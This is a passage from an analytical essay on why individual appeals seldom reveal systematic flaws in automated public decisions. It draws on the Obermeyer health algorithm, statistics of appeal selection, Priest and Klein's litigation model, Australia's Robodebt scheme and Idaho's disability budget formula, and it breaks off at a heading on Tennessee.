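*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a health care algorithm that could have passed both kinds of check. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the cost of each patient's care on the assumption that the patients with the highest costs had the greatest need.

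The cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. At the hospital in the study, the difference averaged about $1,800 a year, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Predicted cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing Black and White patients with the same score, using records for almost 50,000 people. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the proportion of patients above that score who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

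A Black patient with five chronic conditions might score just below the threshold. Her record may be accurate, and her costs may turn out to be exactly what the program predicted. A programmer who compared the code with the specification would find that they matched, because the program was supposed to predict cost. Comparing her record with that of a White patient who has four conditions and the same score would prove little, because two people with equal costs can differ for many reasons, and the bias shows only in averages across many patients.

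The hospital referred patients with scores above the middle of the range, but below the automatic threshold, to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help each one. The doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the disparity. A doctor could well decide that a patient was sicker than her score indicated, as the Allegheny workers did with families, and still have no way to know that the same was true of Black patients generally.

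### What one overturned decision implies

In the running example, the coding flaw caused 50 of the 350 overturned refusals, or 1 in 7. A reviewer who knows nothing else about an overturned case should therefore judge an unrelated mistake to be the more likely cause. All 50 reviewers can reason soundly in this way while the program keeps refusing people because of the flaw.

The 50 appeals are also spread across reviewers, so each reviewer sees one on average. If every appeal is equally likely to go to any reviewer, the number each reviewer sees follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and a probability of 0.02. The chance of seeing exactly k is the number of ways to choose k appeals from 50, multiplied by 0.02^k × 0.98^(50 − k).

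| Appeals from the flaw that a reviewer sees in the year | Probability | Expected number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 18 |
| One | 37% | 19 |
| Two | 19% | 9 |
| Three or more | 8% | 4 |

More than a third of the reviewers never see the flaw. Only about 8% see it three or more times, and three is perhaps the fewest cases that would make a busy person suspect a pattern. Some of the nine who see it twice might notice, but two appeals that arrive at random times in the same year are four months apart on average, and the reviewer handles unrelated appeals about lost letters and mistyped dates in between.

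The odds change a great deal if the reviewer uses more of the file. Suppose a wrong income figure was also the reason 100 of the 300 appeals against scattered errors succeeded, and 2% of those 100 claimants were paid every four weeks, the same share as in the whole caseload.

| What the reviewer takes into account | Overturned cases that fit | Cases from the flaw | Chance that the flaw is the cause |
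|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal was wrong | 350 | 50 | 14% |
| The income figure was wrong | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| The income figure was wrong and the claimant is on four-weekly pay | 52 | 50 | 96% |

In the last row, a single file is almost conclusive. But the calculation depends on facts that are not in the file, such as how rare four-weekly pay is. If half of all claimants were on it, and everything else stayed the same, 100 overturned cases would fit and the chance would be only 50%. The calculation also depends on how many successful appeals came from the flaw, which nobody knows until someone has found the flaw.

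The reviewer would also need a reason to single out the pay interval, because the same file records an employer, a bank, an address, a date of claim and dozens of other details, any of which might have caused the error. A reviewer who already suspects the wage conversion will find one file very persuasive, but others will probably overlook the pay interval.

### Can an alert reviewer find the flaw in one file?

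A good investigator can sometimes find a systematic error from a single case. Suppose the program converts four-weekly wages to a monthly figure twice. A year has about 13 four-week periods, so the right conversion multiplies the wage by 13/12. A claimant who earns $1,200 every four weeks has a monthly income of $1,300, but the program multiplies by 13/12 again and records $1,408.33.

An alert reviewer might divide the wrong figure by the right one, get 13/12, and realise that the program had converted a four-weekly wage to a monthly one twice. A clerk's typing slip would hardly ever produce that ratio. The reviewer would not need a second case, because the program will do the same to the next four-weekly wage. A single case can therefore support a general conclusion when the reviewer knows how the error arose.

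OxRec is the best real example supporting this objection. Its formulas and parameters were public, and the Inspectorate concluded that the faults had made every estimate at least slightly wrong. Tens of thousands of reports a year contained these estimates, and anyone who worked through the published formula by hand for one person could have found a discrepancy with the percentage in the report.

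A single file can contain enough to expose a flaw, so the premise should be only that reviewers seldom have both the means and a reason to carry out the check that would expose it. The means include the inputs, the specification and some arithmetic. The reason is often missing because the case can be resolved without the check. A reviewer who sees $1,408.33 on the decision and a payslip for $1,200 can work out the correct income, grant the benefit and close the appeal. Finding the cause of the discrepancy would take longer and would not change the result for the claimant.

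Skill also helps more with some flaws than with others. A reviewer who recalculated a patient's score in Obermeyer and colleagues' study would have obtained the same score. The Allegheny case falls in between, because workers could see that a score did not fit a family's history but would have needed the tool's inputs to learn why.

### What oversight policies ask of the reviewer

Many governments still rely on a person to review each case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers on American risk assessment tools. It defines "human oversight" as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, which is a form of case-by-case review.

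Twenty of the documents restrict fully automated decisions. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Allegheny County's documents are among those that emphasise discretion. The county said it expected few, if any, unintended harms from the tool, partly because its workers were willing to use their own judgement.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. In most of the research he reviews, people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. He acknowledges the Allegheny study as contrary evidence. But even sensible overrides may not expose a repeated flaw. The published account of that study gives no sign that the workers' overrides led anyone to the faulty queries.

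The policies that call for meaningful involvement come closest to describing an alert reviewer. They generally expect the reviewer to understand how the algorithm works, as well as to have the authority and information that the ICO's standard also covers. Authority and information help the reviewer reach the right decision for the person concerned, while understanding the algorithm might help the reviewer trace a wrong result to its cause.

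Green doubts that explaining a tool's output helps people catch its errors. He cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which a transparent model made people worse at detecting and correcting its errors. These findings suggest that a fuller display would not have exposed the Allegheny fault, but they do not settle the question. A worker who has just read about a family's four earlier referrals may notice that the tool counted none more easily than they would notice a bad prediction.

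## Who appeals, and why appealed cases mislead

Even an alert reviewer sees only the cases that claimants choose to appeal. That choice depends on what claimants understood from the notice, how confident they feel and whether anyone helps them, so appealed cases can differ greatly from the rest.

### From a wrong decision to an appeal

To get a wrong decision reviewed, the person affected has to learn of it, suspect an error, be able to show it, and think a challenge is worth the effort. The appeal rate is therefore the product of the shares of people who get past each step.

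Suppose 80% of people with scattered errors read and understand the notice. Half of them suspect a mistake, half of those who do can show it, and half of those who can show it appeal. The share who appeal is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is the 10% in the running example. If each of the three 50% rates falls to 40% for people harmed by the coding flaw, about 5% of them appeal. Fairly small drops at three steps are therefore enough to roughly halve the appeal rate.

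A repeated flaw can easily discourage people this much. Some never learn of a decision at all, because a program that selects people for extra help may send nothing to those it passes over. A notice that gives only the result leaves the claimant little to check. Even when a notice gives reasons, some errors are harder to spot than others. A claimant who sees the wrong date of birth on a letter notices the mistake at once. The coding flaw produces a wrong monthly income, and to check that figure the claimant has to know how the agency converts four weeks' wages. Many people will trust the computer's arithmetic. The flaw harms only people whose true income is just under the limit, and they will find it easy to believe that theirs was just over.

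The error is also harder to show. The claimant can send in a payslip, but it is supposed to differ from the agency's figure, because the payslip covers four weeks and the agency's figure covers a month. JUSTICE cites Richard Pope's observation that Universal Credit, a large British benefit run mostly online, collects detailed data about its users, while people who want to hold the government to account have little information about the system.

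Some flaws make people more likely to appeal. In 2020 the organisation behind the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, cancelled its final exams and estimated the grades of 175,000 students from coursework and past results. Thousands of people signed a petition complaining of low scores, according to the Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Those students knew what grades to expect and could compare their results with their classmates'. The lower appeal rate in the running example is therefore an assumption about one kind of flaw. More generally, the number of appeals depends on how noticeable an error is, as well as on how many people it harms.

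### Who challenges a decision

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions commissioned interviews with 37 people who had received a decision on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability. Officials decide these claims, but claimants face much the same steps as they would with an automated decision. The resulting report, *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), found that some of those who did not ask for a reconsideration could not remember reading that they had the option. Others were exhausted, or thought nothing would change. People who had never expected to qualify generally accepted a refusal.

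Claimants were most likely to object when they had scored no points or felt that the assessment did not reflect their lives. A few angry claimants requested reconsideration mainly to complain, with little hope of a different award. Whether someone requests reconsideration therefore depends partly on how far the decision fell short of their expectations, and a person with low expectations may accept a serious mistake.

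Appeal rates also vary widely from place to place. Lens (2009), in *Seeking Justice*, reports that fewer than 1% of welfare clients appealed in Texas and Wisconsin, compared with 3.5% in New York State outside New York City and as many as 21% in the city itself, although the whole state has the same laws and hearing system. The city's welfare office may well have made more mistakes, since 81% of people who requested a hearing there obtained relief, compared with 43% in suburban Suffolk County. But Lens also found that virtually all the appellants she interviewed in Suffolk County had encouragement from friends, family, other clients or community organisations, while the people who did not appeal lacked it. She found many of her interviewees through such organisations, which may exaggerate the organisations' importance.

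The 14 people in Lens's study who did not appeal often knew about the mistake and their right to a hearing. They doubted a hearing would help because they saw it as part of the same inflexible agency. The abstract of *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* also reports that nearly all of the 28 people interviewed, whose benefits the agency had cut for breaking work rules, thought the penalty was wrong and knew they could appeal.

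Not knowing that one can appeal seems to matter more in American health insurance. WESA's *Most U.S. adults don't know they can fight insurance denials* (2024) describes a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, in which fewer than half of the people with a coverage denial or billing problem challenged it. The most common reason for not challenging it was that they did not know they could. Healthcare Finance News reported from the same survey that half of those who challenged a denial of coverage got at least some of the care approved.

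Patients with household incomes below $50,000, and their doctors, were less likely than others to challenge a denied claim and less successful when they did, according to research described in Insurance Daily News' *Low-income patients experience greatest financial burden from health insurance claim denials* (2025).

Representatives may also screen out some cases. *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* estimates that 82% of Americans who appealed a disability decision between 2007 and 2014 had a representative. Representatives can take their fees from the back payments their clients win, so they have a reason to prefer strong cases in which a lot of money is owed.

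### Reading an overturn rate

In the running example, 50% of appealed decisions are overturned, but only 4% of all decisions are wrong, because people who receive wrong decisions are much more likely to appeal than people who receive right ones.

Successful appeals correct 350 of the 4,000 errors, or about 9%. They also give a poor picture of what goes wrong. The coding flaw accounts for 25% of the errors but only 14% of the successful appeals, so an analyst who sorted those appeals by cause would put the flaw's share of the errors at a little over half its true value.

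Real figures show a similar gap. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, and any appeals against them up to March 2026. It reports initial decisions separately from reviews of existing awards.

| | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Share with a request for reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
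| Share appealed to a tribunal | 7% | 4% |
| Share of appeals that DWP conceded before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Share of hearings that overturned the decision | 65% | 80% |
| Share of all decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

Award reviews had the higher overturn rate among decisions that reached a tribunal hearing, but the lower rate among all decisions made. One reason is that 93% of the people reviewed kept an award, so fewer had reason to object.

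Neither the 65% nor the 3% is the share of initial decisions that were wrong. The 65% covers only people who persisted as far as a hearing. The 3% leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed and those that DWP corrected earlier, and it may rise because some appeals were still unfinished. A successful appeal may also rest on medical evidence that the original official never had, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

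DWP's concessions also affect the overturn rate at hearings. If the department starts conceding more of its weakest cases, the tribunal hears fewer of them and the overturn rate should fall, even if the original decisions are no better. DWP conceded 37% of appeals against initial decisions in 2020–21 and 17% in 2024–25, so a comparison of overturn rates across those years would need to allow for this change.

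### Errors that nobody appeals

People rarely appeal a mistake in their own favour. Suppose the running example had a second flaw, which understated the wages of people paid twice a month and wrongly gave benefits to 1,000 of them. The agency's error rate would rise from 4% to 5%, but if none of the 1,000 appealed, the overturn rate would stay at 50%.

Appeals therefore push the average error in one direction. If a program pays 1,000 people $10 too little and another 1,000 people $10 too much, its average error is zero. If 100 of the underpaid people then appeal and win, 900 are still $10 short and 1,000 are still $10 over. The average payment is now 50 cents too high, even though reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

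Someone who was overpaid may appeal later, if the agency finds the error and demands the money back. By then the person may have spent the money and lost the payslips. A risk score that is too low may never be appealed. A prisoner has no reason to dispute a low estimate of reoffending, such as those the faulty Dutch software often produced, and anyone a later offence might harm is not a party to the case.

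Property tax has the same gap. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, an assessor estimates each home's value, and the tax bill is proportional to that estimate. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, compared the estimates with sale prices. In Chicago in 2020, the ratio of assessment to price was typically roughly a third lower for a home worth about $543,000 than for a $200,000 home. The owner of the cheaper home might appeal if the assessment was too high, but the owner of the more expensive home had no reason to report one that was too low, even though a low assessment raises other owners' bills if the county needs to raise a fixed sum.

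### Priest and Klein's theory of selection

Priest and Klein asked a similar question about lawsuits, most of which never reach trial, in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains their model and reviews the later evidence.

In the model, every dispute is a point on a line, and the legal standard is another point on the same line. The plaintiff would win every dispute on one side of the standard and lose every dispute on the other. Neither party knows exactly where their dispute lies, so each makes an estimate with some random error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. Call the plaintiff's figure P<sub>p</sub> and the defendant's P<sub>d</sub>. They go to trial if:

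P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

Here C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. If the plaintiff is only slightly more optimistic than the defendant, both gain by settling to avoid the cost of a trial.

Suppose going to trial costs more than settling, and the difference is 20% of the disputed sum. The parties go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks the case falls exactly on the legal standard, that estimate is 50%. If the defendant's view of the case is one standard deviation less favourable to the plaintiff, the defendant's estimate is 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If their views are instead two and three standard deviations on the plaintiff's losing side of the standard, the estimates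 are about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. As both sides get better at predicting the result, the plaintiff's success rate at trial approaches 50%, regardless of the law or the strength of the original disputes. The rate approaches 50% only if both sides have the same amount at stake.

Klerman and Lee conclude that Priest and Klein's general insight, that the cases reaching trial are not a random sample of disputes, has held up better than their prediction of a 50% success rate at trial. Nearly all models and most of the evidence support the general insight. But most studies find success rates other than 50%, and American settlement rates are closer to two-thirds than to the 99% Priest and Klein assumed.

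The direction of selection also varies. In one study of medical malpractice, 10% of claims that involved a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of other claims, so weak claims were overrepresented at trial. In thirteenth-century English private prosecutions, juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties fought out, but only 37% in cases they had tried to settle.

Benefit appeals differ from the lawsuits in the model because a claimant decides alone whether to appeal and does not normally bargain with the agency over the amount. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect half of benefit appeals to succeed, and the 50% in the running example comes only from the number of people assumed to appeal. The model's warning about samples still applies, because an overturn rate describes only the appealed cases. The thirteenth-century and malpractice figures show that nobody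 can safely guess which way this selection skews the rate.

Research on lawsuits can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies the barriers to contesting algorithmic decisions and cautions that the mix of litigated cases may not reflect how common each barrier is. People may never sue over a decision whose workings they cannot see. Gules-Guctas's 71 court dockets on benefit algorithms have the same limitation.

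### What an overturn rate can still show

Priest and Klein went further and argued that nobody could infer anything about the law or its decision makers from success rates at trial. Klerman and Lee reject this, because selection is only partial in practice. Someone who models how cases reach trial can often learn from the results.

The same reply works for benefit appeals, up to a point. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, then:

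overturned ÷ upheld = (wrong decisions ÷ right decisions) × k

The multiplier k is the appeal rate among people with wrong decisions divided by the rate among people with right ones. In the running example those rates are 8.75% and about 0.36%, so k is 24. An analyst who knew this could work back from the 50% overturn rate to the true error rate of 4%. With a different k, the same overturn rate implies something else entirely:

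| How much likelier people with wrong decisions are to appeal (k) | Error rate implied by a 50% overturn rate |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% |
| 24 times | 4% |
| 99 times | 1% |

An agency cannot work out k from the appeals alone. It can estimate k by fully re-examining a random sample of decisions from the whole caseload. But this audit also measures the error rate directly, so the agency then needs the appeals only to track changes between audits.

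Even for this purpose, a single overturn rate is a crude measure. If the coding flaw refused 2,000 people instead of 1,000, with appeal rates unchanged, the overturn rate would rise only from 50% to about 54%. With some 700 appeals a year, chance alone could easily produce a change that large. An analyst would learn more by comparing appeals across groups of claimants, which requires collecting the appeals in one place. But no model can recover errors that nobody appeals, such as those affecting the 1,000 people who wrongly received benefits.

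### Two ways to understand a right to appeal

The Psyche essay argues that individual appeals can make results more regressive, leaving poorer people worse off relative to richer ones. Suppose a grading program favours wealthy schools. Wealthier students whose grades are too low are better placed to appeal than poorer students, and wealthier students whose grades are too high keep them. Appeals would then widen the gap the program created.

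The essay adds that appeals can increase the total number of errors, depending on who appeals and how good the reviewers are. In the running example, 350 people with wrong decisions and 350 with right ones appeal. If reviewers judged 90% of each group's appeals correctly, they would correct 315 errors and create 35. But if 5,000 people with right decisions appealed, the same reviewers would still correct 315 errors but create 500.

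The regressive effect matters more when people compete for something in fixed supply. When a richer claimant wins a benefit appeal, a poorer claimant who did not appeal is no worse off than before, though the gap between them has grown. But one student's higher grade can keep another student from getting a university place if the number of places is fixed.

The evidence on insurance denials supports the claim that better-off people appeal more and win more often. New York City's high appeal rate shows that poor people also appeal in large numbers in some circumstances, and according to the essay, advocacy groups could change the pattern. Liu's study is a partial test of the claim in Chicago, where a new machine-learning model introduced in 2021 roughly halved the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes. The improvement was almost the same when Liu used the values after appeals, so appeals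 did not undo it. But this result concerns only the change, and appeals could have made the tax more regressive by a similar amount before and after the model was introduced.

The essay proposes reinterpreting the right to appeal as a right to complain that the instrument is faulty. Most people understand it as a right to say that the agency got their own case wrong. In the running example, a claimant would argue that the program overstates four-weekly wages, and whoever heard the complaint would examine how often the program errs, whom its errors harm and whether the designers could have done better. The essay proposes assigning this examination to a compulsory audit or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture.

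In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds no general justification for a right to have a human decide. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Huq's standard is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

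Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for keeping an individual right to contest decisions in addition to oversight of whole systems. Both seem useful in the running example. A complaint about the instrument could help the 950 people who were harmed by the flaw and never won an appeal. It would not help a claimant whose letter went missing, because the program is not at fault and only someone who looks at that claim can correct the decision.

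A complaint about the program itself also needs different evidence. Claimants can prove their own income with a payslip, but to prove that the program misreads four-weekly wages in general, they would usually need its code or the results of other people's claims. The British tribunal rules do not list either among the papers that an agency must send.

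## Why overturning a decision leaves the rule in place

Suppose a claimant in the running example gets past all of these obstacles, and the reviewer's written decision explains how the program converts four-weekly wages incorrectly. The agency pays her but leaves the program unchanged, because the reviewer had authority only over her claim.

### What a successful appeal changes

A British or Australian tribunal can replace the decision in front of it, but it cannot reopen the claims of people who never came before it. Some reviewers have even less power. In an Idaho programme that pays for disabled adults to live at home, hearing officers could uphold an official's decision or send it back for reconsideration, but they could not raise anyone's budget themselves, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016).

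A ruling can also affect other people by setting a precedent that later judges must follow. Higher courts set precedents, but first-level tribunals generally do not. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, a law review article based on a study of American disability benefits, describes the same limitation at a higher level. Claimants who lose before the Social Security Administration's own judges can go to a federal district court, but district courts set no binding precedent, and the agency instructs its judges not to consider district court decisions.

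Appeals court rulings bind the agency, but it can limit their effect. Its judges must ignore a new appeals court ruling until the agency announces that the ruling conflicts with its policy. The agency made just over 80 such announcements in thirty years. In 2013 one appeals court held that the agency's judges must give "substantial weight" to a finding by the Veterans Administration that a person is disabled. The agency's rule required them only to consider such a finding, but the agency never announced a conflict.

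Agencies have legitimate reasons for this caution. If some 1,400 judges each followed their local courts, people with the same condition would get different answers in different places. Tribunals can also be wrong. In the FTXB case, the Full Court of the Federal Court held that the Australian tribunal had been. An agency that rewrote its rules after every defeat would sometimes replace a lawful rule with an unlawful one. It can instead appeal and get an answer that applies to everybody.

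But the agency decides whether to appeal. It can also concede, which ends the case before anyone rules on the method. Every year the Social Security Administration asks the federal courts to send back about 15% of the cases that claimants bring, because its lawyers cannot defend the decisions. If a tribunal condemns the method but does not publish its reasons, the next claimant cannot cite them.

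### How Robodebt worked out a debt

All of these features helped keep Australia's Robodebt scheme going. Kyrou (2024) describes how it worked in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Two government departments, which he treats as one, started it as a pilot in 2015 and launched its online platform in September 2016. Before then, officers compared welfare records with tax records and investigated the largest discrepancies by hand, often asking the employer for details.

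Under Robodebt, software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights the report covered. It then compared the result with what the person had declared to the welfare office. Anyone with a discrepancy had to explain it. If the person did not reply, or the department found the explanation unsatisfactory, the department assumed an overpayment, added a 10% "recovery fee" and began to collect. It could deduct money from current benefits, take tax refunds or send in debt collectors. In most cases no official was involved at any stage.

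Suppose a casual worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing in the second half. She claims benefit only in the second half and correctly declares no income. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, an average of $500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
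|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | $1,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Wages after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged wages | None claimed | $325 |

The last figure is $500 − 0.5 × ($500 − $150). The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $175 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,275. With the fee, she is billed $2,502.50, although she owes nothing.

Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In the example, it moves wages from the months when the woman was working into the months when she was claiming. Whiteford, who examined the method for the royal commission into the scheme, writes in an Austaxpolicy article that it worked particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

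In December 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required using the income a person actually received in each fortnight. The government went ahead without changing the law.

### What the tribunal saw

A person with a Robodebt could challenge it at the first tier of Australia's former Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The hearing was private, the claimant was the only party to attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decision. The losing side could ask for a second review, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

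Kyrou cites the royal commission's count of 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as a basis for a debt, and around 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* gives the same figures, also from the commission's report. The responsible minister told Parliament of 424 adverse decisions, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On either count, tribunal members questioned averaging in nearly four out of five of these cases.

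Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the best-known of the decisions. This history draws on his later work on Robodebt. Before deciding, he used a statutory power to put questions of law to the department, and he invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. On 8 March 2017 he set the debt aside, holding that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The Canberra Times reports that he made four more such rulings that year and that the government did not renew his appointment.

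Robodebt therefore gives little support to the premise that one file rarely shows a systematic error. Carney found the flaw in a single file because it was easy to see. The department claimed to know what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, but its only evidence was a total for a much longer period. Hundreds of other decisions raised the same doubt. Everything that should have happened next failed, so Robodebt is the best evidence for the premise that a successful appeal corrects only that case. The scheme raised 794,000 debts, roughly 1,800 for each first-tier decision that questioned the method.

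### Why the department carried on

The department never asked for a second review of a first-tier decision that went against it. Its lawyers examined the rulings and found no error of law that would justify a challenge. The department nevertheless continued the scheme, treating each loss as a matter between itself and one person. It justified this by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted averaging. In later cases, it also failed to tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

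In May 2018, at least one piece of internal advice recommended against challenging a decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly took more than $750 million from 381,000 people, which is about $2,000 each. If the department accepted a decision against it, it lost one such debt, but a public loss on appeal put all of them at risk.

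Disorganisation also played a part. The manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read Carney's ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though the staff had other work. The commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). Nobody told the department's secretary about the adverse rulings, although the law required the secretary to consider them.

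Concealment or neglect alone was enough to keep the method in use. Neglect was not unique to this scheme. The Ombudsman examined how four Australian agencies dealt with tribunal cases and found that most had no agency-wide way of learning from them. The agencies made particularly little use of cases they had settled.

A body outside the department might have examined the decisions together. The royal commission concluded that the Administrative Review Council, whose job was to oversee Australian administrative law, could have monitored the first-tier rulings, but the government had withdrawn the council's funding in the 2015–16 budget.

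### How the scheme ended

Two women eventually took the question to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, but the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato sued a few months later. In November 2019 the Commonwealth conceded her case and the court declared her debt invalid by consent, so no judge heard the two sides argue about whether averaging was lawful.

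The concession in Amato's case was public and carried a court's authority, so it changed the government's policy where hundreds of tribunal defeats had not. That same month the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging.

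Carney had explained the flaw two years and eight months before the orders in Amato's case. In 2021 the judge in the class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, said the government could have spared people the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing so a court could settle the question. Several reforms followed, including a legal requirement that the new tribunal publish its significant rulings.

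### Judges who look for a pattern

Amato's case shows that a court can end a rule, even if this one did so late. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* argues that American federal judges do something similar quite often, and that critics of judicial review have overlooked it. The article separates "errors" from "problems". An error is an occasional mistake by a competent official applying a sound policy. A problem comes from a bad policy, or from an entrenched failing that the agency cannot or will not correct. This is close to the distinction between idiosyncratic and systematic error.

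"Problem-oriented oversight" is the article's term for judges using appeals to identify problems and then pressing the agency to fix them. The name comes from a style of policing in which officers look for the underlying cause of a run of burglaries instead of treating each one separately.

The article sets out a method. A court would sort its appeals by the precise complaint and by the agency judge who made the decision, and record how often it agreed with the complaint. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

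| Complaint | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a doctor's opinion without explaining why | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Assessed the claimant's credibility wrongly | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Overlooked a mental illness | 15% | 55% | 20% |

Judge B does badly on every complaint, which suggests a problem with that judge, but all three judges do badly on credibility, which suggests a shared cause. The Social Security Administration's template for written decisions contained such a cause until 2012, a clumsy paragraph that made judges appear to have assessed credibility improperly. A court that saw the paragraph once could take it for a slip, and would recognise it as standard wording only after several cases.

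The article found no court that uses this method in full, but some judges use a rough version of it. One appeals court listed six earlier occasions on which it had criticised the same immigration judge. A district judge in Wisconsin attacked the Social Security Administration and cited pages of statistics about its record in that court. Occasionally the pattern is large enough to be obvious. After the agency cut off benefits for hundreds of thousands of people in the early 1980s, the share of appealed cases that courts sent back rose from 19% in 1980 to nearly 60% in 1984.

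Judges cannot order a new policy in an ordinary benefit appeal, but they can put pressure on the agency to change an existing one. They can criticise officials by name, threaten the agency's lawyers with sanctions or adopt rules that penalise repeated mistakes. In the western states, if an agency judge rejects the evidence of a claimant's own doctor without giving a good reason, the court treats that evidence as true. If the evidence establishes disability, the agency must pay benefits and cannot reconsider the case to give better reasons.

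The article also argues that appeals find flawed decisions more cheaply than audits do. Between 2011 and 2015, the agency's reviewers found cause for concern in about one in five of the awards they picked at random, while courts sent back 43% of the cases that claimants appealed. The two rates are hard to compare, as the article accepts, because one concerns awards and the other refusals. Finding many flawed decisions also does not guarantee that anyone will recognise the flaw they share.

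Some patterns never reach a court because the agency generally cannot appeal its own judges' awards. David Daugherty, an agency judge in West Virginia, granted 1,280 of the 1,284 claims he decided in one year and later admitted taking kickbacks from a lawyer. His conduct came to light through a whistleblower rather than an appeal.

### Idaho's budget formula

A class action gives a court much more evidence than a series of separate appeals. A few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and their lawyers can demand records about the whole system. *K.W. v. Armstrong* covered about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Each year an assessor recorded each person's needs, and software turned the answers into a budget for care. For one woman in 2011, the program started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation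 and made other similar adjustments.

The state cut many budgets in July 2011, and participants sued. Staff had earlier reconsidered the software's figure in some cases, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. That percentage doesn't show how many budgets were wrong overall, but it should have led someone to examine the formula. Instead, the state abolished the reconsideration and left only an informal review by one of two managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase nobody had defined in writing.

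The lawsuit uncovered how the state had built the formula:

- It began with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010, and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong.
- Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or contained impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person.
- In the end the statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and one region had too few of them.

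State officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. That could be as many as 540 people, but the state had never checked.

None of this was in any participant's file. A woman could prove at a hearing that she needed more help with meals and still learn nothing about the discarded records. Even her own assessment was hard to contest, because the state would not allow the assessor's scoring booklet at hearings.

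Idaho replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound formula, and that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge, Lynn Winmill, answered that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was satisfactory. He held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, which violated the Constitution. Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the formula, he ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve it and test it regularly.

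### Tennessee's eligibility software

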